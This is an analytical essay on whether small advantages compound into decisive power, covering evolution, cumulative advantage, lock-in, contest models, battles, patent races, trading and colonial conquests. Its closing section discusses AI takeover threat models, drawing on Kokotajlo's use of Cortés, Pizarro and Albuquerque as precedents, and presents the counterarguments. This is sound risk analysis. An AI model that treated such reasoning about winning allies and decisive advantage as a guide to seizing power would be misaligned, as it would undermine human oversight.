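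Vaesen and colleagues (2019) went further in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* and left out competition altogether. They concluded that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and random swings in births and deaths might have been enough to wipe out the small Neanderthal populations. In 2020, the climate physicist Axel Timmermann told Archaeology magazine about a model that gave the opposite result. It included migration, interbreeding and rapid climate change, and his team concluded that competition with modern humans was solely responsible.

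All these models end with the Neanderthals' disappearance, so that outcome doesn't distinguish between them, but the path that led to it might. The share of modern humans should have risen almost steadily once they were established if selection strongly favored them, whereas by chance alone it might have reached a middling level and fallen back, perhaps several times. Genetic traces of interbreeding long before the final expansion suggest that earlier groups of modern humans arrived and then failed, which Kolodny and Feldman count against a strong advantage. This evidence isn't conclusive, because modern humans could have gained their advantage later. Evidence of a steady rise wouldn't be conclusive either, since many of the neutral simulations that ended in replacement also looked steady in their final stages.

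Artefacts offer another test. If modern humans spread out of Africa because they had better technology, that technology should appear along their route before they replaced the Neanderthals. But in the Levant, the two groups' tools from before the replacement are indistinguishable. Both tests would benefit from more precise dates, more ancient DNA, and better estimates of how often one band took over another's territory.

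### Humans and other apes

The most commonly cited example of small mental differences with vast effects is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated about six or seven million years ago, and their DNA sequences are about 97.5 per cent alike, according to the figure Flores quotes. There are now about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

The similarity of human and chimpanzee DNA is a poor guide to how much their minds differ, because a few changes in genes that control growth can have large effects on a brain. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, compared encephalisation quotients, which relate an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is smaller than the step from mouse to chimpanzee as a ratio (3 against 5),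 but larger as a difference (5 points against 2). By either measure, the human advantage looks much larger than a few per cent.

Brain size also does not translate directly into power. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the smallest of these brains and the largest chimpanzee brain, which is about 500. Yet people across the range live in the same societies and use the same technology. A common reply to the chimpanzee comparison is that human power comes mostly from accumulated culture. A single person without tools or companions would be unlikely to take over a band of chimpanzees, and for most of our species' history humans were hunter-gatherers with little power over the rest of the planet. Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*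 (2016) reports a model that explains the Neanderthals' replacement in a similar way.

But animals need certain mental abilities to accumulate culture, so it is not a complete alternative to intelligence. Suppose each generation discovers one useful technique and passes on a fixed fraction of all the techniques it knows. If it passes on 90 per cent, the stock levels off at 10 techniques. If it passes on 99 per cent, the stock levels off at 100. After ten generations the two groups have 6.5 and 9.6 techniques, but after 300 they have 10 and 95. A small improvement in teaching or imitation can have a very large effect, but only after a long time, and an observer who compared the groups early on would have no reason to expect it.

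Human numbers grew slowly as well. If about 5 million people were alive 12,000 years ago, the population has grown by an average of only 0.06 per cent a year since then, and most of that growth came in the last few centuries. Chimpanzees have survived it partly because they live in forests and were never complete competitors of humans. In passages that Hardin quotes, Darwin expected competition to be most severe between the closest relatives, because they depend on the same things. Neanderthals, who lived much more like modern humans than chimpanzees do, went extinct.

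## How success breeds further success

In natural selection, a type needs some advantage before it can spread at its rivals' expense, but among people, success can create the advantage. A scientist who wins a prize finds it easier to get money for the next project, and a song at the top of a chart attracts more listeners, even if neither was better than its rivals at the start.

### The Matthew effect

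The sociologist Robert Merton described how success breeds further success among scientists in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates told his colleague Harriet Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers remember the famous name, and when they make the same discovery independently, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much are given more and those who have little lose even that.

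In one of his examples, the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name was somehow missing from it. A committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

Extra credit compounds because recognition brings scientists better laboratories, students and funding, which help them make the next discovery. Merton called the general principle cumulative advantage, by which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". He reported that six American universities had trained 22 per cent of PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of those who went on to win Nobel prizes. Their graduates were therefore about eight times as likely as others to win one. These figures cannot show whether the six gave their students a better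 start or attracted better students.

### How strong the feedback must be

A simple model with an urn of coloured balls shows when past success produces a runaway leader. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball, and someone adds one more at each step. The chance that the new ball is black is

b^γ/(b^γ + r^γ),

where b and r are the numbers of black and red balls so far, and the power γ (gamma) sets how strongly past success counts.

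If γ is below 1, the leader's chance of getting the next ball is smaller than its share. With γ at 0.5, a colour that has 80 per cent of the balls gets the next one only two times in three, so the shares drift back towards half each. If γ is exactly 1, the leader's chance equals its share. The shares settle at a level that depends on luck in the early draws, and every level from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If γ is above 1, the leader's chance exceeds its share. With γ at 2, a colour with 80 per cent gets the next ball 94 per cent of the time, and eventually one colour gets every new ball.

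The next step is to give black an edge by multiplying its term in the formula, b^γ, by 1.1.

| γ | Neither colour has an edge | Black has a 10 per cent edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They settle at 50:50 | They settle at about 55:45 |
| 1 | They settle at a random split | Black very slowly takes nearly everything, but red is still ahead a third of the time after 2,000 draws |
| 2 | One takes nearly everything, and each is equally likely to | One takes nearly everything, and 55 per cent of the time it is black |

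With γ at 2, the edge hardly affects which colour wins, because early luck matters far more. When the colours start equal, either is as likely to be drawn first, yet the one that is goes on to take nearly all the draws 88 per cent of the time. Drawing more balls cannot correct this early luck, because it changes the odds of every later draw, whereas points in tennis are almost independent, so luck partly cancels out over a long match.

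Strong feedback leaves someone with almost everything, but often not the one who had the advantage. People who argue that small advantages compound tend to miss this. An observer who found an urn full of black balls might conclude that black was far superior, when it could easily have won by luck.

The edge matters more if the rivals are already large when the feedback begins. If each colour starts with 100 balls instead of one and γ is 2, black wins about seven times in eight with its 10 per cent edge. With 1,000 balls each, black wins almost every time.

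### Technologies that lock in

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to rival technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he argued that small accidents early on can leave an economy stuck with a technology, even if a better one was available. He had worked out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

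In the model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. If A gets far enough ahead by chance, every later customer chooses A, even those who naturally prefer B. Arthur called this lock-in.

Suppose technologies A and B can each win over the other's supporters with a lead of 10 adopters. The market then locks in after about 100 adoptions on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. If B needs a lead of 12 to win over A's supporters but A still needs only 10 to win over B's, A wins about 55 per cent of the time. A's stronger appeal improves its chances only slightly, but the winner still gets the whole market. If adoption did not improve the technologies, customers would follow their own tastes and the two would share the market equally.

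Arthur thought petrol cars might have beaten steam cars in this way. In the United States, petrol gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers switched to petrol, and further development went into petrol engines. Later engineering studies suggested that steam might have done as well or better with equal development, though Arthur advised caution about such claims. The direction of clock hands is a purer case. Some early clocks, including one from 1433 in Florence cathedral, ran anticlockwise, but that convention disappeared after about 1550 although it was no worse than clockwise.

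Two competing technologies that improve with use can both survive, without lock-in to either, if the improvements eventually run out. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades.

### Rerunning history

It is very hard to tell from records alone whether a winner was better or luckier. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) compares the urn in which γ is 1 with a world without feedback, where each person has a fixed chance of success that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Every sequence of successes and failures has the same probability in both, so no statistical test on these records can tell them apart. The paper also proves that any model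 based on fixed differences between people has a counterpart that generates the same data through feedback alone.

Experiments can separate the two explanations. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts in effect reran the history of a small music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it. One in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

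The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world in each run. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both runs, all eight worlds had a wider gap between hits and flops than the group that saw no download counts. Ranking the songs by popularity widened the gap further and made the hits differ more from world to world.

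Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality between songs stayed relatively stable as more people joined, with no sign that one song would eventually take the whole market. However, the researchers deliberately kept the feedback weak, and they expected marketing and media attention to make it much stronger in real markets.

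In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not stay reversed.

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) tested whether success breeds further success by giving some people on real websites an early success at random. On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, 70 per cent of the projects that received a donation from the researchers attracted more from others, compared with 39 per cent of the rest, according to National Geographic. On Wikipedia, 40 per cent of the editors to whom the researchers gave an award later received one from someone else, compared with 31 per cent of the other editors, according to TIME's *This is what actually predicts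 success*.

Twice as much funding produced less than twice as much success, and help made the most difference to people who had very little, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a press release from University College London. A head start of this kind can help someone who has very little without setting off a runaway process. As Gelastopoulos and colleagues summarize it, the early success multiplied people's later rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time.

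The results for online petitions were weaker. The researchers added signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions, and 66 per cent of these gained at least one more signature, compared with 52 per cent of the others. But the effect on how fast people signed was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later repeated the test with 400 petitions and found that more initial signatures brought more later ones, but the effect was small.

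### Research grants

A single early success can have much larger consequences in a career. The Dutch research council awards early-career grants worth €250,000 to applicants who score above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical scores, so which of them win is close to random. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared what happened to the two groups afterwards.

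| | Just below the cut-off | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, not counting the original grant, a difference of about €180,000 per person. Yet Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had increased the winners' publications or citations. The winners may have won more funding later because reviewers took the first grant as evidence of quality, or because the grant gave the winners time to write better proposals.

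Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often for later grants. Of those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44 per cent of the earlier winners and 25 per cent of the earlier losers succeeded. Assuming these success rates don't depend on how many people apply, the difference in applications accounts for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the gap in grants won. Bol and colleagues found that the losers applied less often because they chose not to enter later competitions, not because they had left academia or moved abroad.

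The average difference in funding between winners and losers grew from about €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight. But Gelastopoulos and colleagues describe the winners as bringing in money at roughly twice the losers' rate throughout. The widening gap matters a great deal to the scientists who missed out, but with the ratio about steady, one group is far from ending up with all the money.

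A study of British medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that early grants led to more research income later, but not to differences in other academic results across the whole sample. Among women, however, those who won grants had more citations and more influence in their fields than those who did not.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They studied junior scientists who had applied for major grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Compared with narrow winners, those who narrowly missed out were more likely to leave the system, but those who stayed later produced work with more impact.

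One possible reason is that rejection removed less determined or less able scientists. Suppose that half of 100 rejected scientists produce a highly cited paper 20 per cent of the time, and the other half 10 per cent. If ten people from the weaker half give up, the average for the rest rises from 15 to 15.6 per cent, although nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues concluded that departures probably did not explain the whole difference. Failure may also have taught the survivors something or made them work harder, and success may have made some winners complacent.

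The American and Dutch results are compatible, because the American result concerns the impact of scientists' work and the Dutch result concerns the money they received. Early success can bring a scientist more funding without making the research any better. In both countries, the number of grants a scientist held would, on its own, have been a poor guide to who did the best work.

### Why large firms seldom keep compounding

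Success in business can feed on itself, because profits can pay for expansion and expansion can bring more profits. The economist Alfred Marshall saw that if a firm's costs kept falling as it grew, one firm would eventually take over its industry. As W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute notes, Marshall could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Some internet markets look like this, and AI developers may benefit from similar feedback through data and investment. Arthur's internet examples include Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over AltaVista, but Myspace and AltaVista were early leaders too, and their good start did not protect them.

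In most industries, being larger does not make a firm grow faster in percentage terms. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size. The rule is only approximate. Small, young firms often grow faster if they survive, which works against the leaders.

Under Gibrat's rule, a firm twice as large as its rival adds twice as much business each year, but the ratio between them does not tend to rise. Luck still drives firms apart. If growth varies at random by about 20 percentage points from year to year, two firms that start level will typically differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 after 25 years. A firm that starts twice as large as its rival has about a 31 per cent chance of being smaller by then.

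Expansion also becomes harder as opportunities run out. A firm with 60 per cent of a market cannot double its sales there unless the market grows. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because engineers build on the best dam sites first.

Few companies last long enough for a small advantage to compound. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Daepp and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly a decade, whatever their industry, and older companies were about as likely to disappear in a given year as younger ones. If past success reliably made companies stronger, the older ones should have been safer, although age is only a rough measure of a company's success.

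A firm that grows 2 per cent faster than its rival each year needs 35 years to double the ratio of their sizes. With a half-life of ten years, only about 9 per cent of firms survive that long. Many of the others merged with another company or sold themselves to a competitor rather than failing, and those deals may have left the business in fewer hands.

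## Races and battles in which a narrow edge takes the whole prize

A small advantage can be decisive without decades of compounding if a single contest determines who gets everything. Two armies may fight over one territory, or two laboratories may race for one patent, and the loser gets nothing however close it came. The value of a narrow edge then depends on how reliably the slightly stronger side wins.

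### The contest success function

Economists describe that relationship with a contest success function. In the best-known version, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, side A's chance of winning is

A^m/(A^m + B^m),

where A and B are the strengths the two sides bring to the contest. The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss, and the higher m is, the more reliably the stronger side wins. (The urn model of cumulative advantage uses the same formula, with past successes in place of strength.) If the sides can divide the prize, the formula can also give A's share of it.

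| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 10 per cent edge | Chance of winning with twice the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |
| 20 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Repetition is one source of decisiveness. If a tennis player's strength is measured as the ratio of points won to points lost, a single point has a decisiveness of 1 and a best-of-five match roughly 14.

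Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a version that depends on the gap. Chess ratings use the gap version, in which A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − B))) and k sets the decisiveness, as m does in Tullock's formula. With k at 0.04, a side with 110 units beats a side with 100 about 60 per cent of the time, and 1,010 units beat 1,000 equally often. In the ratio version, a value of m that gives 60 per cent in the first case gives only 51 per cent in the second.

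The two versions also differ in what happens to a side that does not fight. Under the ratio formula, it loses everything to an opponent who commits any effort, so some resistance is always better than none. Under the gap formula with k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing against 100 units still keeps about 2 per cent of the prize, so surrender can make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none, but the second still gets 7 per cent of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited battles on open ground with full information, and the gap formula suited conflicts in which the losers have refuges and the winners get tired or distracted.

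### When the weaker side gains ground

Both formulas take strength as given, but each side chooses how much of its resources to spend on fighting. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argued that poorer contenders have reason to fight harder, and so often improve their position relative to richer ones. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor.

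In a simple example, one side has 200 units of resources and the other has 100. Each divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they share according to the ratio formula with m at 1. Each side then does best by putting 75 units into fighting, which is 37.5 per cent of the richer side's resources but 75 per cent of the poorer side's. They split the remaining 150 units equally, so the poorer side catches up with the richer one, although both end with less than they started with.

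If m is 5 instead, the poorer side spends everything it has on fighting and the richer side spends about 119 units. The richer side gets 71 per cent of what is left, or 2.4 times as much as its rival, so its relative position improves. In this example, the richer side starts to gain on the poorer one when decisiveness passes about 4.3. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in the laboratory, sometimes with the same partners throughout and sometimes with new ones each round, and found support for the paradox.

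That example covers only one round. If the winner can use its gains in the next fight, decisiveness also determines whether a balance of power can last. Suppose two sides divide a territory according to their fighting strength, and each then spends the same fraction of its land's output on the next fight. Each round raises the ratio between them to the power m. If m is 0.5, a ratio of 1.1 shrinks to 1.05 after one round and 1.02 after two. If m is 2, it grows to 1.21 after one round, 1.46 after two and 446 after six.

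The weaker side can stop this by fighting harder, but only if it acts early. When m is 2 and the ratio is 1.1, it can keep the ratio from growing by spending a fraction about 5 per cent larger than its rival's. Once the ratio is 21, it would have to spend 4.6 times its rival's fraction.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, used a fuller model and found that rivals can coexist with no authority above them only if decisiveness is low and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise the balance between them gives way to hierarchy or disorder. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that the balance breaks down when decisiveness exceeds 1 and that the model treats each side as a single actor. In a group, each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. When Hausken accounted for this, the balance survived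 even at high decisiveness, although it became easier to upset.

Other models of repeated conflict give more support to the idea that power concentrates. Papazyan (2026) treats power as an asset that families accumulate and that raises their chance of winning later conflicts. In this model, a few families generally end up with most of the power and resources in large societies with unchecked political competition. In *Fighting Against the Odds*, whoever wins today has an advantage tomorrow, for instance through control of the army and police. Each fight is therefore worth more than its immediate prize, and unequal rivals may have long, severe conflicts even where the weaker side would make little effort in a single-round model.

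### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described how a numerical advantage can grow within a single battle. In his model, published in 1916, every fighter can fire at any enemy, and every fighter disables enemies at the same average rate c. The losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are still firing:

dA/dt = −cB and dB/dt = −cA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. With 1,100 fighters against 1,000, this difference is 1,210,000 − 1,000,000 = 210,000. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side still has √210,000, or about 458 fighters.

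| Smaller side | Larger side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.10 |
| 800 | 922 | 1.15 |
| 500 | 678 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 469 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 458 | – |

The advantage compounds because each loss also reduces the fire a side can return. The larger side still loses 642 fighters to disable 1,000. If the enemy were split into two groups of 500 and fought one group at a time, the larger side would lose far fewer and finish with about 843 fighters.

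Better fighters can make up for smaller numbers, but their advantage in effectiveness must be larger than the enemy's advantage in numbers. In this model, an army's strength is its fighters' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, so the 1,000 would have to be 21 per cent more effective than the 1,100 to fight them to a draw. An army outnumbered two to one would need fighters four times as effective.

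All this depends on everyone in both armies being able to fire. In a narrow pass where soldiers can only fight one against one, evenly matched soldiers die in equal numbers. The larger army's extra men make no difference until the end, when it has 100 survivors.

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer points out that the contest success function gives the same result when m is infinite. Allowing for luck makes small battles much less predictable. If every surviving fighter is equally likely to score the next hit, a side with 10 per cent more fighters wins about 65 per cent of the time when 11 fight 10, about 88 per cent when 110 fight 100, and more than 99.9 per cent when 1,100 fight 1,000. Luck matters less in a larger battle, as it does in a longer tennis match.

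Real battles fit the square law poorly. An equation of this kind closely reproduces the daily strength of the American force on Iwo Jima in 1945, but analysts chose its values for each side's effectiveness to match the outcome, and they had no daily record of Japanese losses. For Kursk and the Ardennes, where daily figures exist for both sides, neither the square law nor the basic alternatives to it fit particularly well.

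Success in battle also seems to rise more gradually with strength than Lanchester's equations imply. His square law would give a sudden jump from certain defeat to certain victory. T. N. Dupuy drew curves of success against relative strength for Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Hirshleifer reports that the curves are generally steepest slightly to one side of equal strength, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units.

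One reason is that armies seldom fight to the last man. If the smaller side in the example withdrew after losing 200 of its 1,000 fighters, the larger side would have lost 178, and the ratio of larger to smaller would have risen only from 1.10 to 1.15. Most of the compounding happens late in the battle, so a side that can retreat avoids it.

### Patent races and the follower who gives up

In a patent race, the leader takes the whole prize because its rivals drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make a rival do so.

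In the first model, two firms pay for research as long as they stay in the race, and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. A firm's chance of success at any moment starts low and rises with experience. A firm on its own would expect a profit, but if both stayed in until the end, both would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and neither can speed up.

The argument works backwards from later in the race. At some point the leader will have enough experience to expect to break even by continuing, whatever its rival does. The follower, always slightly less experienced, would still expect a loss at that point and would have to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower knows it cannot outlast the leader and drops out at the start, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

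Fudenberg and colleagues call this result ε-preemption, after epsilon (ε), the usual symbol for a tiny quantity. It requires that the follower can't become the favourite while the leader keeps working, though the follower might still win the patent by luck. Earlier economists had studied the opposite extreme, races in which past research doesn't affect the current chance of discovery. No firm can get ahead in such a race, so none has a reason to give up before the end.

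The more realistic cases lie in between. Suppose the firms must make a preliminary invention before developing the final product. A less experienced firm may get lucky and finish this first stage before its rival, which makes it the new favourite and may force the former leader out. That possibility can be enough to keep the follower in the race. Depending on costs and the value of the patent, the follower may still drop out at once, continue for a limited time, or continue unless the leader completes the first stage early.

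A follower can also catch up if its rival doesn't notice in time. In another of the models, a firm can rest, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8, two steps cost 20, and the leader needs one more step to finish.

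| Follower's position | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 30 | 30 |
| One step behind | 80 | 0 |
| Two steps behind | 92 | 0 |

A follower two steps behind drops out, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace. A follower one step behind cannot drop out every time, because a leader who expected that would move at the cheaper pace, and the follower could then pay 20 for an even chance of winning 100. Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable. The follower drops out 76 per cent of the time and otherwise takes two steps, while the leader takes two steps 60 per cent of the time. The follower wins about one race in 20. If the firms could observe each other more often, a one-step lead would be smaller, and in the limit they would compete only when exactly level.

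Christopher Harris and John Vickers developed related models in 1985 and 1987. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups them with the 1983 paper as studies of preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards. In the 1987 model, where progress is uncertain, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. The leader's extra effort tends to widen a small lead, even if the follower stays in the race.

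Secrecy helps the follower in the 1983 model, but it can also help a firm pull ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI developers and finds that if rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond.

In preemption, the follower drops out because it expects to lose money, so the leader wins the prize without getting any better at research. This depends on the follower having something better to do. A company that abandons a patent race can spend its research budget elsewhere, but a state that expects its rival to conquer it may have no such alternative, and may go on competing at odds that would make a company quit.

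### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading provides unusually precise measurements of the value of a small speed advantage. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index suddenly changes in Chicago, other markets briefly still display offers for related assets at the old prices. Trading firms race to accept those offers, a practice known as latency arbitrage, while the traders who made them race to cancel.

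Exchanges process messages one at a time, so if several firms react to the same news with identical equipment, one of them still gets all the profit. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that this rule leads firms to spend heavily on tiny gains in speed. They estimated that one type of trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

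Most market records omit failed attempts to trade, so they don't show the races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) includes the failed attempts, using about 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. It found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. These races accounted for about 22 per cent of the trading volume in those shares.

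The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, time enough for light to travel about 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it sooner.

The three most successful firms won about 55 per cent of the races, and the top six won 82 per cent. But the top three also lost about 66 per cent of the races, and the top six lost 87 per cent. The wins and losses overlap because two or more of these firms often competed in the same race. Their large share of the wins therefore partly reflects how often they took part, and no single firm won nearly all the races.

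The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winning trade was losing money one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that all races together were worth around £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This is a lot of money for the firms involved but little relative to the market, at about £42 for every £1 million of shares traded.

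A firm that wins thousands of these races does not gain control of the market. Each prize is limited by how far the price has moved and how many shares are still on offer at the old price, so a firm already winning a race would not double its profit by doubling its speed. It can spend its profits on faster equipment, but its rivals can too, and they have bought microwave links, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. Within about a decade, firms went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths.

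The prize also depends on the exchange's rules. An exchange could collect orders over a short interval and match them together in an auction, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would usually make no difference. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating latency arbitrage in this way would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. They noted that the firms profiting from the races have a strong incentive to keep the existing rules.

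## Conquests and one-sided wars as evidence

Some small forces have conquered whole empires, whereas a trading firm that wins a race by a few microseconds earns a few pounds. Writers on AI cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas, and modern wars between armies with unequal technology, as evidence that a limited advantage can bring decisive power. These cases support that conclusion only if the advantages were limited and other forces with the same advantages did not usually fail.

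### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

A participant in Katja Grace's reading group offered the sixteenth-century Spanish as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. A few hundred men had conquered a large empire, and he thought it was no fluke because both Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had done it. Daniel Kokotajlo developed the example in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He added the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque and gave roughly these figures.

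| Commander | Own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Seized the emperor and then the capital, Cuzco; Spain controlled the region by 1572 |
| Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | Took a string of strategic ports |

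Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even if its technology and diplomacy are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He thinks a takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes assume. He adds that he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

The Spaniards' weapons had clear limits. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many gave up metal armour for the local kind, which HistoryNet describes as quilted cotton two to three inches thick, though Spanish projectiles could still pierce it at close range. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had practised on earlier expeditions.

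But an advantage can be large without resembling science fiction. Armies in Europe and Asia had used iron weapons and cavalry for more than 2,000 years, while the Aztecs and Incas had neither. That gap is much larger than an advantage of 1 or 2 per cent.

The conquests do show one kind of compounding. Kokotajlo's short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Cortés fought the city-state of Tlaxcala before allying with it. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed in Mexico to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. By the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish and 75,000 native soldiers, according to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. On those figures, his army had grown about 150-fold in two years.

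Feedback this strong can produce a runaway leader, but it also makes early luck matter a great deal, as in the urn model. Cortés nearly lost his whole force several times. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant suggested that once an advantage passes some threshold, a conqueror's gains depend mainly on how much there is to conquer. Another pointed out that no empire has ever covered the world. Large premodern empires seem to have had a limit of around 60 million people, and the Mongol empire, which grew to about 110 million, split within a generation.

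### Epidemics and allies

Matthew Barnett, an early critic of Kokotajlo's essay, replied that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and measles, which Native Americans lacked. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, which had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Barnett also noted that people in most of Africa had immunity to the same diseases, and that Europeans did not conquer those regions until the late nineteenth century.

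Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even if an epidemic had removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, the Spaniards would still have conquered a region 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett objected that a country that loses 90 per cent of its people loses far more than 90 per cent of its power, because its chain of command collapses and many survivors are ill or blind. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was nearer 50 per cent. He added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

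The timing partly supports each of them. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and taken the emperor hostage, so it cannot explain how he got that far. But it struck before the final siege, and the next emperor, Cuitláhuac, died of it within months of taking power. Later epidemics killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. A much larger share of the Spaniards survived, which made it easier for them to dominate the people who had helped them win.

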